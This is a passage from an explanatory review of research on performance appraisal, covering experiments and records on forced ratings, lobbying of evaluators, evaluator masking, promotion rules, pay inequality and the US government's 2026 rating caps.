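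Chat also seemed to make bribes more effective. When workers could both chat and bribe, half of the undeserving workers who bribed got the bonus, compared with none of the 11 who didn't. Without chat, the difference between those who bribed and those who didn't was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Gneezy and colleagues warn that these groups are small, but the result gives some support to Milgrom and Roberts' advice that a firm should start by limiting access to decision-makers.

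### Forced ratings for people who work alone

Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, had supervisors rate individual workers, whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Some supervisors could rate as they liked, while others had to give a spread of grades. Workers produced about 6% to 12% more under the forced distribution.

The probable reason is centrality, the tendency of supervisors to bunch their ratings, which leaves workers little to gain from performing well. In an earlier version of the paper, Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2010) report that output also rose in later rounds when supervisors who were free to rate as they liked chose to differentiate. This suggests that differentiation itself helps, and that a forced distribution is one way to get it from supervisors who would otherwise avoid it.

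The benefit was less clear when participants had already experienced free rating. This is a serious qualification because an established firm that introduces a forced distribution usually imposes it on people used to something else. When workers could easily sabotage each other, the forced distribution did harm.

### Forced ratings in teams

Colleagues can hurt each other's results in less blatant ways than sabotage. Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021), in *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, ran three experiments with students in Germany, each with 20 teams of one supervisor and three employees. In every round, the supervisor divided a pot of money among the employees. Half of the supervisors could divide it as they wished, while the others had to give two-thirds to one employee, one-third to another and nothing to the last.

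In one experiment, each employee sorted a pile of playing cards into sequences alone. In another, the three employees sorted the piles together. In the third experiment, they had to work out facts such as the population of Brazil in 2016 from clues. All three employees knew that Germany had 83 million people. One also knew that Germany had 36 million more people than Spain, another that Egypt had 49 million more than Spain, and the last that Brazil had 112 million more than Egypt. Anyone who had all the clues could calculate the answer, 208 million. The employees could share their clues in a chatroom that the supervisor could not see.

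| | Free ratings | Forced ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sort cards alone | 313.9 seconds | 273.9 seconds |
| Time to sort cards as a team | 395.2 seconds | 471.6 seconds |
| Average error in the answers | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Words each employee wrote in the chatroom | 62.9 | 40.5 |

Forced ratings made people about 13% faster when they worked alone, consistent with Berger and colleagues' findings, and about 19% slower when they worked together. In the chatroom, employees wrote fewer messages about the task, while small talk did not clearly decline. They seem to have held back specifically what might help a colleague beat them. There were only ten teams under each rule, but the differences remain significant when each team counts as a single observation.

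Loberg and colleagues think fairness is part of the explanation. Employees considered forced ratings less fair than free ratings when they had to cooperate, but not clearly so when they worked alone. In the team version of the card task, the supervisor could time only the whole team, not each employee, but under forced ratings still had to give one employee nothing.

Supervisors who could choose the payments mostly avoided such a harsh distribution. When the team sorted cards together, 58% of the supervisors' payments were exactly one-third of the pot, and in the experiment with clues 70% were. These experiments therefore compare a harsh forced distribution with something close to equal pay. They support Lazear's argument for pay compression where colleagues can easily help or hurt each other. A milder rule that still gave the lowest-rated employee a decent bonus would probably do less damage,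 though Loberg and colleagues expect it would also do less to speed up people who work alone.

Forced ratings have more mixed results for creative work. In *Forced Rating Systems from Employee and Supervisor Perspectives*, Cardinaels and Feichter (2021) had supervisors rate employees on a creative task. Employees worked no harder and performed no better under forced ratings than under free ones, and the forced ratings had some harmful side effects. Cardinaels and Feichter had predicted that forced ratings would help less when supervisors have to judge something as subjective as creativity. This makes sense, because an employee has little reason to try harder for a top rating if she can't predict what will earn it.

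Sinnemann, Brkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Right Way*, found the opposite for creative work in groups. Groups under forced ratings came up with better ideas and chose better among them. In video recordings, their members spoke more, interrupted each other more and were less likely to leave the work to others.

Nüesch worked on both this study and the one with the cards and clues, so the conflicting results are unlikely to come from different research teams using different methods. They may come from what people gain by sharing. Someone who suggests an idea in a discussion helps the group and also shows their own ability, whereas someone who passed on a clue in the hidden chatroom helped a rival and got no credit from the supervisor. If this is right, forced ratings should do most harm where the person giving the ratings can't see colleagues helping each other. This is still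 a guess, because no experiment has yet varied the visibility of help while keeping the task the same.

### When colleagues do the rating

A firm might try to escape lobbying by having colleagues rate each other, as many do in 360-degree reviews. But colleagues who compete for the same reward have a reason to mark each other down. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) tested this in *Tournaments and Office Politics* with 160 students in groups of eight. For half an hour, the students printed letters, addressed envelopes by hand and put the letters inside. Then they counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality. An experimenter did the same. Afterwards, the researchers hired a US postal worker with no stake in the outcome to count the envelopes and judge whether the post could deliver them.

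In the simplest version, students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. When the researchers added a $25 prize for the best producer and only the experimenter's assessment counted, students produced about 1.1 more envelopes each, an increase just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). When pay and the prize depended on the average assessment of all eight raters, seven of whom were rivals, output fell by about 2.5 envelopes, to below its level without a prize.

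The students cheated each other when their ratings counted towards the prize, crediting each other with about two fewer good envelopes than the postal worker did. They even marked each other down by almost one envelope when there was a prize but their ratings had no effect on it, so part of the sabotage seems to have come from rivalry rather than calculation. When there was no prize, they rated each other slightly generously.

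Output fell mainly because many students didn't trust their rivals to report their work accurately, which gave them less reason to do it well. When rivals' ratings could decide the prize, only 60% of students thought the others would count their envelopes correctly. In the published version, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) again conclude that competition for a prize raises effort only when there is no office politics of this kind. According to Corgnet and colleagues, Balafoutas and colleagues (2017) got the same result with professional auditors at a conference, so it isn't limited to students.

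Moving the ratings from a single boss to people who gain from a colleague's bad rating is therefore no improvement. Competition caused the harm here, so peer ratings may be harmless or even useful where nobody is competing for a prize.

### What short tasks among strangers leave out

The size of these effects depends on numbers the researchers chose. In the experiment without managers, Corgnet and colleagues set the value of a boost so that someone who did nothing but boost would appear to have produced 400 cents' worth, more than the 340 cents people typically produced when they couldn't boost. If boosting had been less rewarding, people would have done it less and production would have fallen by less than 26.3%. That figure therefore doesn't estimate how much production a real firm loses to lobbying, though the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to an office than its size.

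Boosting was also useless by design, unlike the extra work that some of the Chinese graduates did to please their evaluator. The managers had little information beyond a figure on a screen, whereas managers in a firm may have worked beside someone for months. They also never had to decide who was suited to a more senior job, a decision in which a manager's knowledge is most useful and a rigid rule can do most harm. Both simplifications make equal pay look better than it would in most firms.

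The longest sessions lasted about two and a half hours, and most participants had no reason to expect to work together again. Colleagues who share an office for years can refuse to help someone who hoards information, which might make forced ratings less damaging. But Loberg and colleagues point out that in a group larger than three, two employees might form an alliance to get ahead of the rest. Real appraisals also come after months of work and can affect a whole career, which Loberg and colleagues think could strengthen both the good and the bad effects of forced ratings. Over the years, managers might learn whose reports to distrust, or become fonder of the people who flatter them.

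Participants in these experiments also worked under whatever pay rule the researchers assigned them and could not respond by taking another job, as many of Houston's managers did after the Tenneco takeover. The experiments therefore cannot measure whom a rule would attract or drive away. Forced ranking can change who works at a firm, since some firms use it to dismiss their lowest-ranked employees, and other employees may leave because they dislike it.

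## Field experiments on evaluators, promotion and pay

Only one of the four field experiments most directly relevant to managers' discretion, the study of Chinese graduates in township jobs, was designed to detect lobbying.

Normally, the provincial personnel department chooses one of a graduate's two bosses as her evaluator. The process is opaque, and the bosses' own opinions play a part. A high rating is therefore weak evidence of lobbying, because the evaluator may have been chosen partly because he already thought well of her. To address this, in September 2017 the researchers chose the evaluators at random for all 3,785 graduates, who worked in 788 townships. They told two-thirds of the graduates the result immediately. They told the rest only that one of their two bosses would count, and revealed which one at the end of the evaluation year. Withholding the result like this is called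 masking, which means hiding from the person being evaluated which of several possible evaluators will count.

The researchers did not tell the bosses or the graduates' colleagues which boss they had chosen as the evaluator. In June 2018 they asked both bosses to rate each graduate from 1 to 7, although only the evaluator's rating counted. They also ran an anonymous survey of up to five colleagues in each graduate's office.

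### Why masking halves the return to courting one boss

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* includes a small model of the graduate's choices. She divides a fixed amount of time between three kinds of activity:

- *X* is common work that both bosses see and value, such as helping villagers to claim benefits.
- *x*₁ and *x*₂ are useful tasks that only boss 1 or only boss 2 assigns or sees.
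- *u*₁ and *u*₂ are flattery and personal favours for boss 1 or boss 2.

Her performance, from the township's point of view, is all the useful work added together:

*P* = *X* + *x*₁ + *x*₂

Boss *j* (1 or 2) gives her the score

*Y*ⱼ = α*X* + *x*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ

An hour spent on one boss alone raises his score by 1, and an hour of common work raises each boss's score by α. Each boss ignores what the employee does for the other, and gives as much credit for flattery as for work on his own tasks.

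Suppose α is 0.7 (an invented figure). If the graduate knows boss 1 is her evaluator, an hour devoted to him raises the score that counts by 1, while an hour of common work raises it by 0.7. Under masking, boss 1 has a 50% chance of being the evaluator, so an hour devoted to him is worth 0.5 on average. Splitting the hour between the two bosses is also worth 0.5, because only half of it goes to the evaluator. An hour of common work is still worth 0.7, since both bosses see it. She therefore moves time from courting her boss to common work. She may still spend some time courting him, because in the model each activity becomes more burdensome the more she does it.

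If the model is right, when the graduate knows which boss evaluates her, that boss should rate her higher than the other boss does. Hiding the evaluator's identity from her should close this gap and raise the other boss's rating. The evaluator's own rating could rise or fall, because she would do more work that benefits both bosses but give him less special attention.

### What the graduates did when they knew

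When graduates knew who their evaluator was, he rated them 0.31 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on average than the other boss did. When the evaluator's identity was masked, he rated them 0.10 points lower than the other boss did, a difference that could be due to chance. A cruder measure, whether the evaluator was the more positive of the two bosses, also showed a clear gap only when graduates knew who he was. But the difference between the two schemes on that measure could be due to chance (p = 0.25).

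Random selection rules out the possibility that the evaluators liked their graduates better to begin with. The gap also doesn't seem to come from evaluators learning of their role and becoming more supportive. In the revealed scheme, 65.5% of the bosses said they didn't know whether they were the evaluator until they had finished their ratings, and the gap was almost the same among them as among those who knew.

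The graduates' own answers suggest how they won the higher ratings. Among those who knew their evaluator, a boss's being chosen for the role raised the share of tasks they attributed to him by about 3 percentage points, and the chance that they said their most important task came from him by about 7 points. They also improved more in the areas he considered important. The evaluators didn't report assigning more tasks than the other bosses, so the graduates seem to have chosen to pay more attention to the evaluator's tasks. None of these patterns appeared under masking. Each is statistically significant alone, but the three together are not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10).

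Colleagues noticed some of this. When asked to guess which boss would be more positive about a graduate, they picked the evaluator 57% of the time in the revealed scheme, according to VoxDev, although nobody had officially told them who the evaluator was.

In the same experiment, evaluators rated graduates from their own home county 0.19 points higher than other graduates, but only when the graduates knew who the evaluator was. Evaluators knew where graduates came from under both schemes, so a simple preference for people from home should have appeared under both. De Janvry and colleagues conclude that the favouritism arose mostly because graduates found it easier to influence someone from the same place. In Prendergast and Topel's model, favouritism comes from supervisors' own preferences, which would call for a different remedy. If favouritism depends on employees lobbying, a firm may be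 able to reduce it without limiting supervisors' authority.

### What masking did to their work

The table compares graduates under masking with those who knew their evaluator:

| | Average | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | 5.23 | +0.217 |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | 5.19 | +0.049 (not significant) |
| Other boss's rating (1 to 7) | 5.11 | +0.215 |
| Monthly pay, all graduates | 2,104 yuan | +49 yuan (2.3%) |
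| Monthly pay, nurses | 1,852 yuan | +116 yuan (6.2%) |

The rise in colleagues' ratings is about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The two bosses' ratings changed as the model predicts.

Pay is a useful measure here because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the graduate. Basic pay is the same for everyone in the same county, job and year of entry, so differences in pay reflect bonuses, which depend on factors such as attendance and overtime. Nurses can earn the largest bonuses, mainly by taking night shifts at about 20 yuan each, and their extra pay under masking equals the bonus for nearly six more night shifts a month. But the comparison included only 193 nurses, and chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. The statistical evidence is stronger for the 2.3% difference in pay across all graduates.

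Masking did not clearly change how many graduates got permanent posts. This is expected, because promotion depended on the evaluator's rating, which masking hardly changed. The township got more of the common work from the graduates without having to promote more of them.

### How far to trust the results

Of the 3,785 graduates, 929 (24.5%) dropped out of the study, most of them because they or their bosses moved to another post, which ended the relationship being studied. Others passed the civil service exam or went to graduate school. Masking didn't affect how many graduates left or what kind of people they were, so the two schemes remained comparable. The results also largely held under a statistical method that allows for selective dropout, though the pay estimates became less precise. The comparisons between bosses cover only the 1,940 graduates, about half of the original number, for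 whom both bosses returned ratings.

Because of dropout, the results may also describe graduates who had more reason to lobby than the group as a whole. Someone who can pass the exam or get into graduate school needs her evaluator's approval less than someone who can't.

The reliance on colleagues' opinions is a bigger worry. De Janvry et al. defend it by arguing that the colleagues worked closely with the graduates and mostly had permanent posts already, so they weren't competing with them. The graduates also had no reason to court their colleagues, since the provincial government had told them that only the evaluator's opinion would count. Still, the colleagues were generous, and on average 71% of them placed the graduate among the top 10% of performers in the organisation. This does not bias the comparison if they were equally generous under both schemes. But people tend to dislike seeing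 a co-worker court the boss, and the colleagues could partly tell who was doing it. Some of the increase in their ratings may therefore reflect relief at less courting rather than better work. The pay figures are the best evidence against this explanation, although they cover only a small part of what the graduates did.

De Janvry and colleagues are most cautious about flattery, which they could not observe. Graduates in the masked group were 3 percentage points less likely to name their personal relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job, compared with an average of 15%. They were also slightly more likely to believe that hard work pays off. Both results are consistent with a decline in flattery but could have other explanations, and the researchers take no strong position on how common flattery was.

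That caution matters because in the model masking improves performance only by reducing flattery. The evaluator's tasks and common work count equally in *P*, so moving an hour from one to the other does not change *P*. If the graduates flattered very little, either common work is worth more to the township than the evaluator's tasks, or the township gained less than the ratings suggest. The first is plausible, since a graduate who knows her evaluator has little reason to do work that only her other boss cares about. But the experiment did not measure what each kind of work was worth.

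The study therefore has good evidence on lobbying, reasonable evidence on effort, and only suggestive evidence on information. Under masking, the average difference between the two bosses' ratings of the same graduate fell by 0.10 points from 0.90. Ratings that agree more may be more accurate, but nobody knew the graduates' true performance.

### An alternative to removing discretion

Masking reduced influence activity but still let the evaluator rate the graduate as he saw fit. Under either scheme, each extra point from the evaluator was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the graduate's chance of a permanent post, while the other boss's rating made no clear difference.

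Making pay depend less on the boss's opinion gives employees less reason to lobby, but also less reason to work. Masking which boss does the evaluation costs very little, and it reduces the return to courting one boss without changing the return to common work.

A township could in theory give graduates the same incentives as masking does by averaging the two bosses' ratings, because each would then count for half. But officials told the researchers that the government prefers a single evaluator, which masking preserves, because two sharply different ratings of the same graduate could cause it political or legal trouble.

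Masking needs at least two people who know the employee's work about equally well, and in many firms only one person sees enough of it to rate it. De Janvry and colleagues point out that masking may not improve performance if one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the organisation can identify him and commit to using him.

Masking also does nothing to stop influence that works on every evaluator. If a thick report or staying late for show impresses both bosses, these tricks work as well under masking as without it, and they become more attractive relative to courting one boss. The same limit would apply to hiding evaluators from an AI model in training. The experiment was also too short to show whether graduates would eventually learn to court both bosses. They showed no sign of it in the first year, when they worried less about their relationships with supervisors.

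### Promotion by measured performance

Sierra Leone's Ministry of Health went further and tried replacing the manager's judgement with a measure of output. *Promotions and Productivity* (Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta, 2025) reports an experiment in 372 local health units with 2,009 community health workers, part-time employees who visit households to give basic care and advice. When a unit's supervisor post falls vacant, one of its health workers gets the job. The head of the unit usually chooses which one, and many workers believed that knowing the head personally helped.

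In a random half of the units, the ministry switched to promoting the worker with the best record. The researchers measured performance by asking households how many visits they had received and how long the visits lasted. Ten months later, workers under the new rule were making 22% more visits than those under the old system, and their visits were 15% longer. They did not neglect the households that needed them most.

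Only nine supervisor posts fell vacant during the study, so workers were responding almost entirely to the prospect of being promoted. The three best workers in each unit, who had a realistic chance of promotion, increased their visits more than the rest. The effect also appeared larger where the supervisor was close to retirement.

Deserranno and colleagues also examined what happens when promotion is worth more. Supervisors earned 67% more than health workers, but about two-thirds of the workers misjudged a supervisor's pay. The researchers told workers the true figure in a random half of the units, chosen independently of which units got the new promotion rule. Among workers who learned that supervisors earned more than they had guessed, visits rose by 23% under the new rule and fell by 27% under the old one. The fall is statistically firmer than the rise. The researchers had planned to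 compare the two promotion systems in this way, but not to split workers by their guesses, so both figures need confirmation.

Deserranno and colleagues found no evidence that the fall came from workers lobbying harder for a more valuable promotion. Workers who learned of the higher pay were no more likely to have been in touch with the head of their unit, and did not report spending more time on activities other than seeing patients. The researchers think low morale is the likelier cause, because a large reward looks unfair when it goes to the head's friends. These checks are weak evidence about lobbying in general, because the workers lived in scattered villages and half had never spoken to the head. They also covered only the news about pay, so they don't show whether the new promotion rule reduced lobbying.

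The experiment measures effort well. It shows that a rule can motivate people better than a manager's discretion if it rewards the right things and employees can't easily manipulate the measure. Deserranno and colleagues got their figures from households, which had little reason to lie. They warn that governments usually rely on employees' own reports, which tend to be inflated, and that counting only visits could lead workers to neglect quality. They also suggest that fixed rules may be better for morale than discretion where promotion by merit isn't feasible, but they did not test a seniority rule. The evidence on seniority rules comes from reforms.

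The results only partly support pay compression. Under the old system, learning that supervisors earned more than expected discouraged workers, but learning that supervisors earned less than expected did not encourage them. Under the new rule, learning that supervisors earned less than expected reduced visits by 21%.

### Giving managers the figures

A firm can also measure output and let the manager decide how to use the result. *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) describes a German retail bank that tried this in 2003. Until then, branch managers had divided a bonus pool among their staff based on their own impressions of each person's work. From July to December, managers in 23 branches could see the profit each employee had brought in, while managers in more than 250 other branches could not. The bank told the managers who had the figures to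 use them when setting targets and dividing the pool, but they could still take other things into account.

Employees in these branches arranged about 10% more appointments with customers, and profits rose by about 2%. Because the trial included so few branches, the true increase in profits could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 4%. The gain came from large branches, with profits rising by about 5% in the largest fifth and not at all overall in the smallest.

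Manthei and Sliwka explain this by the manager's limited attention. A manager with ten employees can't watch all of them closely, and will sensibly concentrate on whatever earns the most. At this bank that was loans, which brought in more than 90% of profits, so employees had less reason to sell anything else. Once managers had complete figures, profits from investment products rose by 18%, while those from loans hardly changed. In small branches, where the same people sold everything, employees sold more investment products but fewer loans. Large branches may also have gained more for other reasons, such as managers having more time to sell products themselves.

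The figures also led to some gaming. The bank announced the trial two months in advance, and employees in the chosen branches immediately arranged more appointments. But profits rose only in July, when individual measurement began. Appointments made in June were followed by unusually high profits in July, which suggests employees held back some sales until they would get credit for them.

Appointments and profits are measures of effort. Manthei and Sliwka had no data on lobbying, or on the individual bonuses that would show whether managers judged people more accurately. They emphasise that the managers had both figures and their own judgement, so the experiment did not test one against the other. It supports giving an evaluator better information. This might also make flattery less effective, because a manager who knows what each employee sold has less need to rely on impressions, but nobody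 tested this.

### Equal and unequal pay for the same work

*The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2016) reports an experiment in India in which workers had no manager to lobby. Any benefit of equal pay must therefore have come from something other than less lobbying, which makes the experiment useful for judging pay compression.

The researchers employed 378 workers full-time for a month in small factories in the state of Odisha. The workers sat in units of three, and all three made the same product, such as rope or brooms, each working alone. Everyone earned a flat wage for each day they came to work. In some units all three got the same wage. In others, wages followed the workers' ranking by output in a training period, with a gap of less than 5% between one rank and the next. The researchers also varied the level of the equal wage, so they could compare people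 who earned exactly the same amount but whose co-workers earned different amounts.

Workers paid less than both their co-workers produced 22% less than similar workers on the same wage in units where everyone earned the same, and their attendance was 12 percentage points lower. The better-paid workers in unequal units also came to work less often, though each absence cost them a day's wage. Breza and colleagues suspect that resentment made the workplace unpleasant for everyone. On the last day, they paid each unit according to the height of a tower it built, and unequal units built towers that were 17% shorter.

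The harm from unequal pay depended on whether workers could see who produced more. The researchers randomly assigned products to units, and output was much easier to compare for some products than for others. The published version of *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018) reports that unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points where output was hard to compare. It had no discernible effect on output, attendance or cooperation when workers could clearly see that their better-paid co-workers produced more.

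The experiment measured effort, including attendance, but not lobbying, and it did not involve ratings. It still adds to the case for pay compression in jobs where output is hard to observe. Firms also rely on subjective evaluation in these jobs, so equal pay could prevent both resentment and lobbying.

After the training period, nobody in the experiment could earn a raise or a further contract by working harder. Pay differences could therefore do harm, but they could not motivate effort, which is the main reason given for having them. For this reason, Breza and colleagues say that their results don't show which pay structure is best for a firm.

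## Forced ranking in practice: company records and the US government's 2026 rule

None of these field experiments tested a forced distribution. We have to rely on other evidence of its effects in real workplaces: company stories, one unusually detailed set of personnel records, and a US civil service reform that is only a few months old.

### Company stories

General Electric (GE) made forced ranking famous in the 1980s. Under its chief executive, Jack Welch, GE classed 20% of its employees each year as top performers, 70% as average and 10% as poor, and fired those in the last group. Bond (2025), in *Cut to the Curve*, writes that GE's impressive performance in those years helped make the system popular elsewhere. But that performance is weak evidence for ranking, because Welch also bought, sold and closed many businesses.

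The stories against ranking are no stronger as evidence. Bond mentions that Microsoft copied GE's model and that it backfired among engineers who were building an operating system together. This would fit the laboratory finding that forced ratings damage teamwork, but the source is a post on a company blog. David Cote of Honeywell and Howard Schultz of Starbucks have blamed ranking systems for their decisions to leave GE and Xerox, respectively. We hear their accounts because they became famous, while people who got a mediocre rating and stayed are rarely asked about it.

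Press reports cited in the *Management Science* article *Forced Ranking Systems and Gender Gaps in Job Tenure* show that opinion has also swung back and forth. In November 2013, MSPowerUser reported that Microsoft was abolishing stack ranking, four days after AllThingsD reported that Yahoo's staff resented a new ranking system. A Deloitte article declared forced ranking dead in 2014, but in January 2023 the New Hampshire Union Leader ran an article on why companies couldn't give it up. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Meta was urging managers to identify and push out low performers, though a firm can do that without requiring a fixed number of them.

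Firms adopt forced ranking when they want to make big changes and drop it when they are unhappy, and they usually change other things at the same time. Their decisions therefore show what managers believed about ranking without showing its effects.

### Nominees who missed the cut

Bond's own study is much better evidence. Bond followed all 6,740 employees of a multinational pharmaceutical company through the appraisal for 2016 and then recorded who quit. Bond also sat in on 18 of the meetings where managers settled the ratings.

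The company wanted no more than 20% of its employees to receive one of the two top ratings, "Outstanding" and "Exceptional". Managers knew this but nominated about 26%. Executives then lowered 251 of the 1,774 nominees (14%) to "Solid", the rating that three-quarters of the company received. This left 22.2% of employees with a top rating.

The effect of a top rating is easier to see by comparing nominees who received it with nominees who didn't, since their managers thought all of them deserved it. Comparing all top-rated employees with everybody else would show little about that effect, because the top-rated are probably better at their jobs and have better offers elsewhere. Bond cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of the French Academy, which has 40 seats. The person who would have been the 41st member may be just as good as the 40th but is left out. If the choice between two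 such people is more or less arbitrary, any later difference between them probably comes from the choice itself, much as in an experiment that assigns people by lottery.

At this company, the choice of whom to downgrade seems to have been fairly arbitrary. Executives far from the nominees' daily work made most of the cuts. They tried to spread the disappointment evenly, so they cut more often where a manager had nominated several people. The previous year, 28% of the downgraded employees and 29% of the other nominees had received an "Exceptional" rating. The following year, managers nominated both groups equally often, and both were equally likely to get a top rating.

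Within 18 months, 16% of the downgraded employees had quit, compared with 10% of the nominees who kept their rating (p < 0.01). The company lost about 40 of the 251 downgraded employees, whom it had considered among its best, roughly 15 more than it would have lost at the lower rate.

Bond's headline figure, that downgraded employees were at least 34% more likely to quit, is less secure. It comes from a survival model, which compares how fast people in each group leave. The result falls short of the usual standard of significance (p < 0.10) without adjustment for other differences, but meets it once Bond allows for the number of nominees on each team.

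A bigger problem is that the model seems to leave out the employees who stayed. It includes only 283 of the 1,774 nominees. Its reported log-likelihood, a measure of how well it fits, is −1,319.5, and the figure would be about −1,318 if all 283 had left and the rating made no difference. If the employees who stayed were left out, the 34% describes how much sooner downgraded leavers left, not how many more downgraded employees left. Bond reports that other statistical methods gave consistent results but doesn't print them. The simple comparison of 16% with 10% doesn't have this problem and shows a larger difference.

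The same caution applies to the paper's highest estimate, which Bond gives as "206% higher". The ratio is 2.06, so the rate is 106% higher, or about double. In the model, the effect also varies with the number of nominees on a team. The doubling is for a team with no nominees, but anyone nominated by their manager is on a team with at least one. For a team with two nominees, the model gives an increase of about 42%.

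### Managers undid the ranking with bonuses

The cap limited the ratings managers could give but left them considerable freedom over bonuses. A top rating came with a higher bonus range, but the ranges overlapped so much that a manager could easily pay a "Solid" employee more than an "Exceptional" one, and many did. Downgraded employees received an average bonus of $40,502, compared with $29,414 for nominees who kept their rating. The downgraded employees also received more as a share of salary, so the gap doesn't simply reflect higher-paid people losing their ratings.

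Managers openly told downgraded employees that their extra money had come from top-rated colleagues, and told those colleagues why their bonuses were low. A senior vice president in finance described giving one employee, "Blair", the top rating, then taking money from Blair and from someone who was about to leave so that another employee, "Chris", would get the same bonus as Blair. When they spoke in mid-February, Chris was furious at being rated "Solid" for the first time in his life, and he left on 28 April.

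Firms use forced distributions to identify their best people. At this firm, the ratings and the bonuses gave contradictory records of who those people were, and the bonuses better reflected what managers thought.

Downgraded employees left more often despite their larger bonuses, and Bond concludes that the extra money failed to keep people. But the bonuses weren't assigned at random, so the study can't show how many more would have left without them. Downgraded employees who quit had received about $16,000 more than those who stayed, though the money probably didn't drive them out. Managers may have paid most to the people they were most afraid of losing, or the largest bonuses may have gone to senior staff with the best offers elsewhere.

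The company also paid well above the market rate, so few of its employees could have earned more by leaving. Bond acknowledges that bonuses might do more to retain employees at an ordinary firm, but expects cutoffs to do more damage where managers have less freedom to make up for them.

### What else could explain the departures

Downgraded employees were about a year and a half older than the other nominees, had spent a year less at the company, and were somewhat more likely to be men. Employees with less service are often more likely to quit, whatever their rating. The result holds in Bond's models, which control for these differences, but those same models seem to leave out everyone who stayed.

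In a footnote, Bond says the difference in length of service could mean that networking or politicking played a part. Someone who has worked there longer knows more of the people in the meeting. The study did not measure influence activity, and this footnote is the closest it comes to discussing it.

Cause and effect might also run the other way, if executives gave scarce top ratings to others because they knew someone was planning to leave. Bond thinks this unlikely, because the executives who made the cuts were too far from the employees to know their plans. Managers, who did know, sometimes did the opposite. One gave a top rating to a woman he thought would probably be gone within the year, because it was "a good thing to do".

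Managers might also have nominated people they were afraid of losing. Bond checked this by looking only at managers who nominated one person, since they presumably had less reason to add names out of that fear. The pattern was similar, though the smaller sample made it less certain.

The downgraded employees may have been right to worry about their careers, and some of those who quit may have made a sensible move. The company told them that a "Solid" rating would not affect their chances of promotion, but only 5% of them were promoted in the following year, compared with 10% of the nominees who kept their rating. Bond points out that the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other factors. The adjusted estimate still puts the odds of promotion about a third lower for downgraded employees, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be large or zero.

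Bond favors envy and damaged self-image as explanations, but the records don't measure feelings. The evidence on envy is mixed. If envy drove people out, downgrading should have had the largest effect on teams with many successful colleagues. One of Bond's checks suggests it did, but in the main models the effect was smaller on teams with more nominees.

### What the cap cost the company

Even if the rating did cause the difference in departures, it is unclear whether losing a top rating drove people out or keeping one persuaded people to stay. Bond argues for the first, because downgraded employees also quit almost twice as often as ordinary "Solid" employees. But "Solid" employees are not a good comparison, since they probably get fewer job offers.

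The distinction matters a lot to the company. About 1,500 people kept their top rating. If its scarcity made them value it enough to lower their quit rate by one percentage point, the cap would have prevented about 15 departures, as many as it caused. Nobody knows whether it did, because there was no similar company without a cap for comparison.

The study doesn't measure effort either. Laboratory workers produced more under forced ratings when they worked alone, and something similar might have happened here. Bond doubts that the top rating made people more productive, because those who received it were no more likely than the downgraded to earn a top rating a year later. This is a weak test, though, because a cap could make everyone work harder for a top rating without changing the next year's ratings.

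We can reasonably conclude that a strict cutoff drives out some good people and that reassurance and money don't fully prevent it. These records can't show whether the company would have been better off without the cutoff.

### The US government lifts its ban

The same question now affects far more people because the US government has dropped its ban on forced distributions. OPM, the government's personnel office, once proposed ending the ban for ordinary staff, but in 1995 it agreed with critics that forced distributions were incompatible with managing performance well. OPM's *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), which proposed the new rule in February, criticizes the 1995 decision for giving little explanation.

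In September 2025 OPM published a final rule, *Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025), that lifted the ban for the Senior Executive Service, the government's top layer of managers. A second rule, effective on 6 August 2026, lifted it for most other employees.

Federal ratings run from Level 1 ("Unacceptable") to Level 5 ("Outstanding"). According to OPM's *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025), an agency with at least five career senior executives may give no more than 30% of them a Level 4 or 5, starting with the ratings for fiscal year 2026. The president can waive the cap by certifying that an agency's executives did outstanding work. The rule for other staff lets OPM set the cap, and in late September 2026 OPM set it at 40% for Levels 4 and 5 together. Neither cap applies to political appointees.

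OPM calls this a "standardized distribution", but acknowledges in its *Questions and Answers on 5 CFR part 430, subpart B Final Regulations* that people often use that term and "forced distribution" interchangeably. It is milder than GE's version because it sets no quota for low ratings and doesn't require anyone to lose their job for ranking last. Agencies can also give fewer high ratings than the 40% cap allows, since Federal News Network quotes OPM as calling it "a ceiling, not a target".

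### OPM's case for the caps

OPM mainly argues that the old ratings no longer distinguished between employees. In fiscal year 2024, 42.7% of staff below the senior ranks on the five-level scale received a 5 and 21.7% received a 4. At agencies that used a four-level scale, almost 90% received one of the top two ratings. From 2022 to 2024, only 0.5% of employees on the five-level scale were rated below "Fully Successful", the middle rating. FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule* reports that OPM blames lenient supervisors who want to avoid confrontation or don't expect their own bosses to support them.

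In a 2024 government-wide survey, only 47% of employees agreed that their work unit recognised differences in performance in a meaningful way, the lowest share for any question. OPM also argues that it is hard to pay the best people a worthwhile bonus when most of their colleagues qualify for one too.

OPM also makes a much weaker argument that ratings are inflated. It contrasts the 88% of employees who think their own unit usually meets its customers' needs with the public's near-record distrust of government, and treats the gap as a sign of inflation. But people distrust the government for many reasons unrelated to how well a clerk processes pension claims.

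The high ratings could also be accurate. A supervisor who compares each employee with a written standard may find that most exceed it, especially if the standard is low. OPM could respond by raising the standards, and in 2019 it asked agencies to write clearer ones. But the share of top ratings was still very high in 2024, which is probably the best argument for a cap.

However, the caps limit only high ratings, and OPM also objects that agencies rate almost nobody as a poor performer. The new rule may make that problem worse, because it abolishes Level 2 from fiscal year 2027. A supervisor with a slightly disappointing employee will then have to choose between "Fully Successful" and "Unacceptable", and a supervisor who dislikes confrontation will probably choose "Fully Successful".

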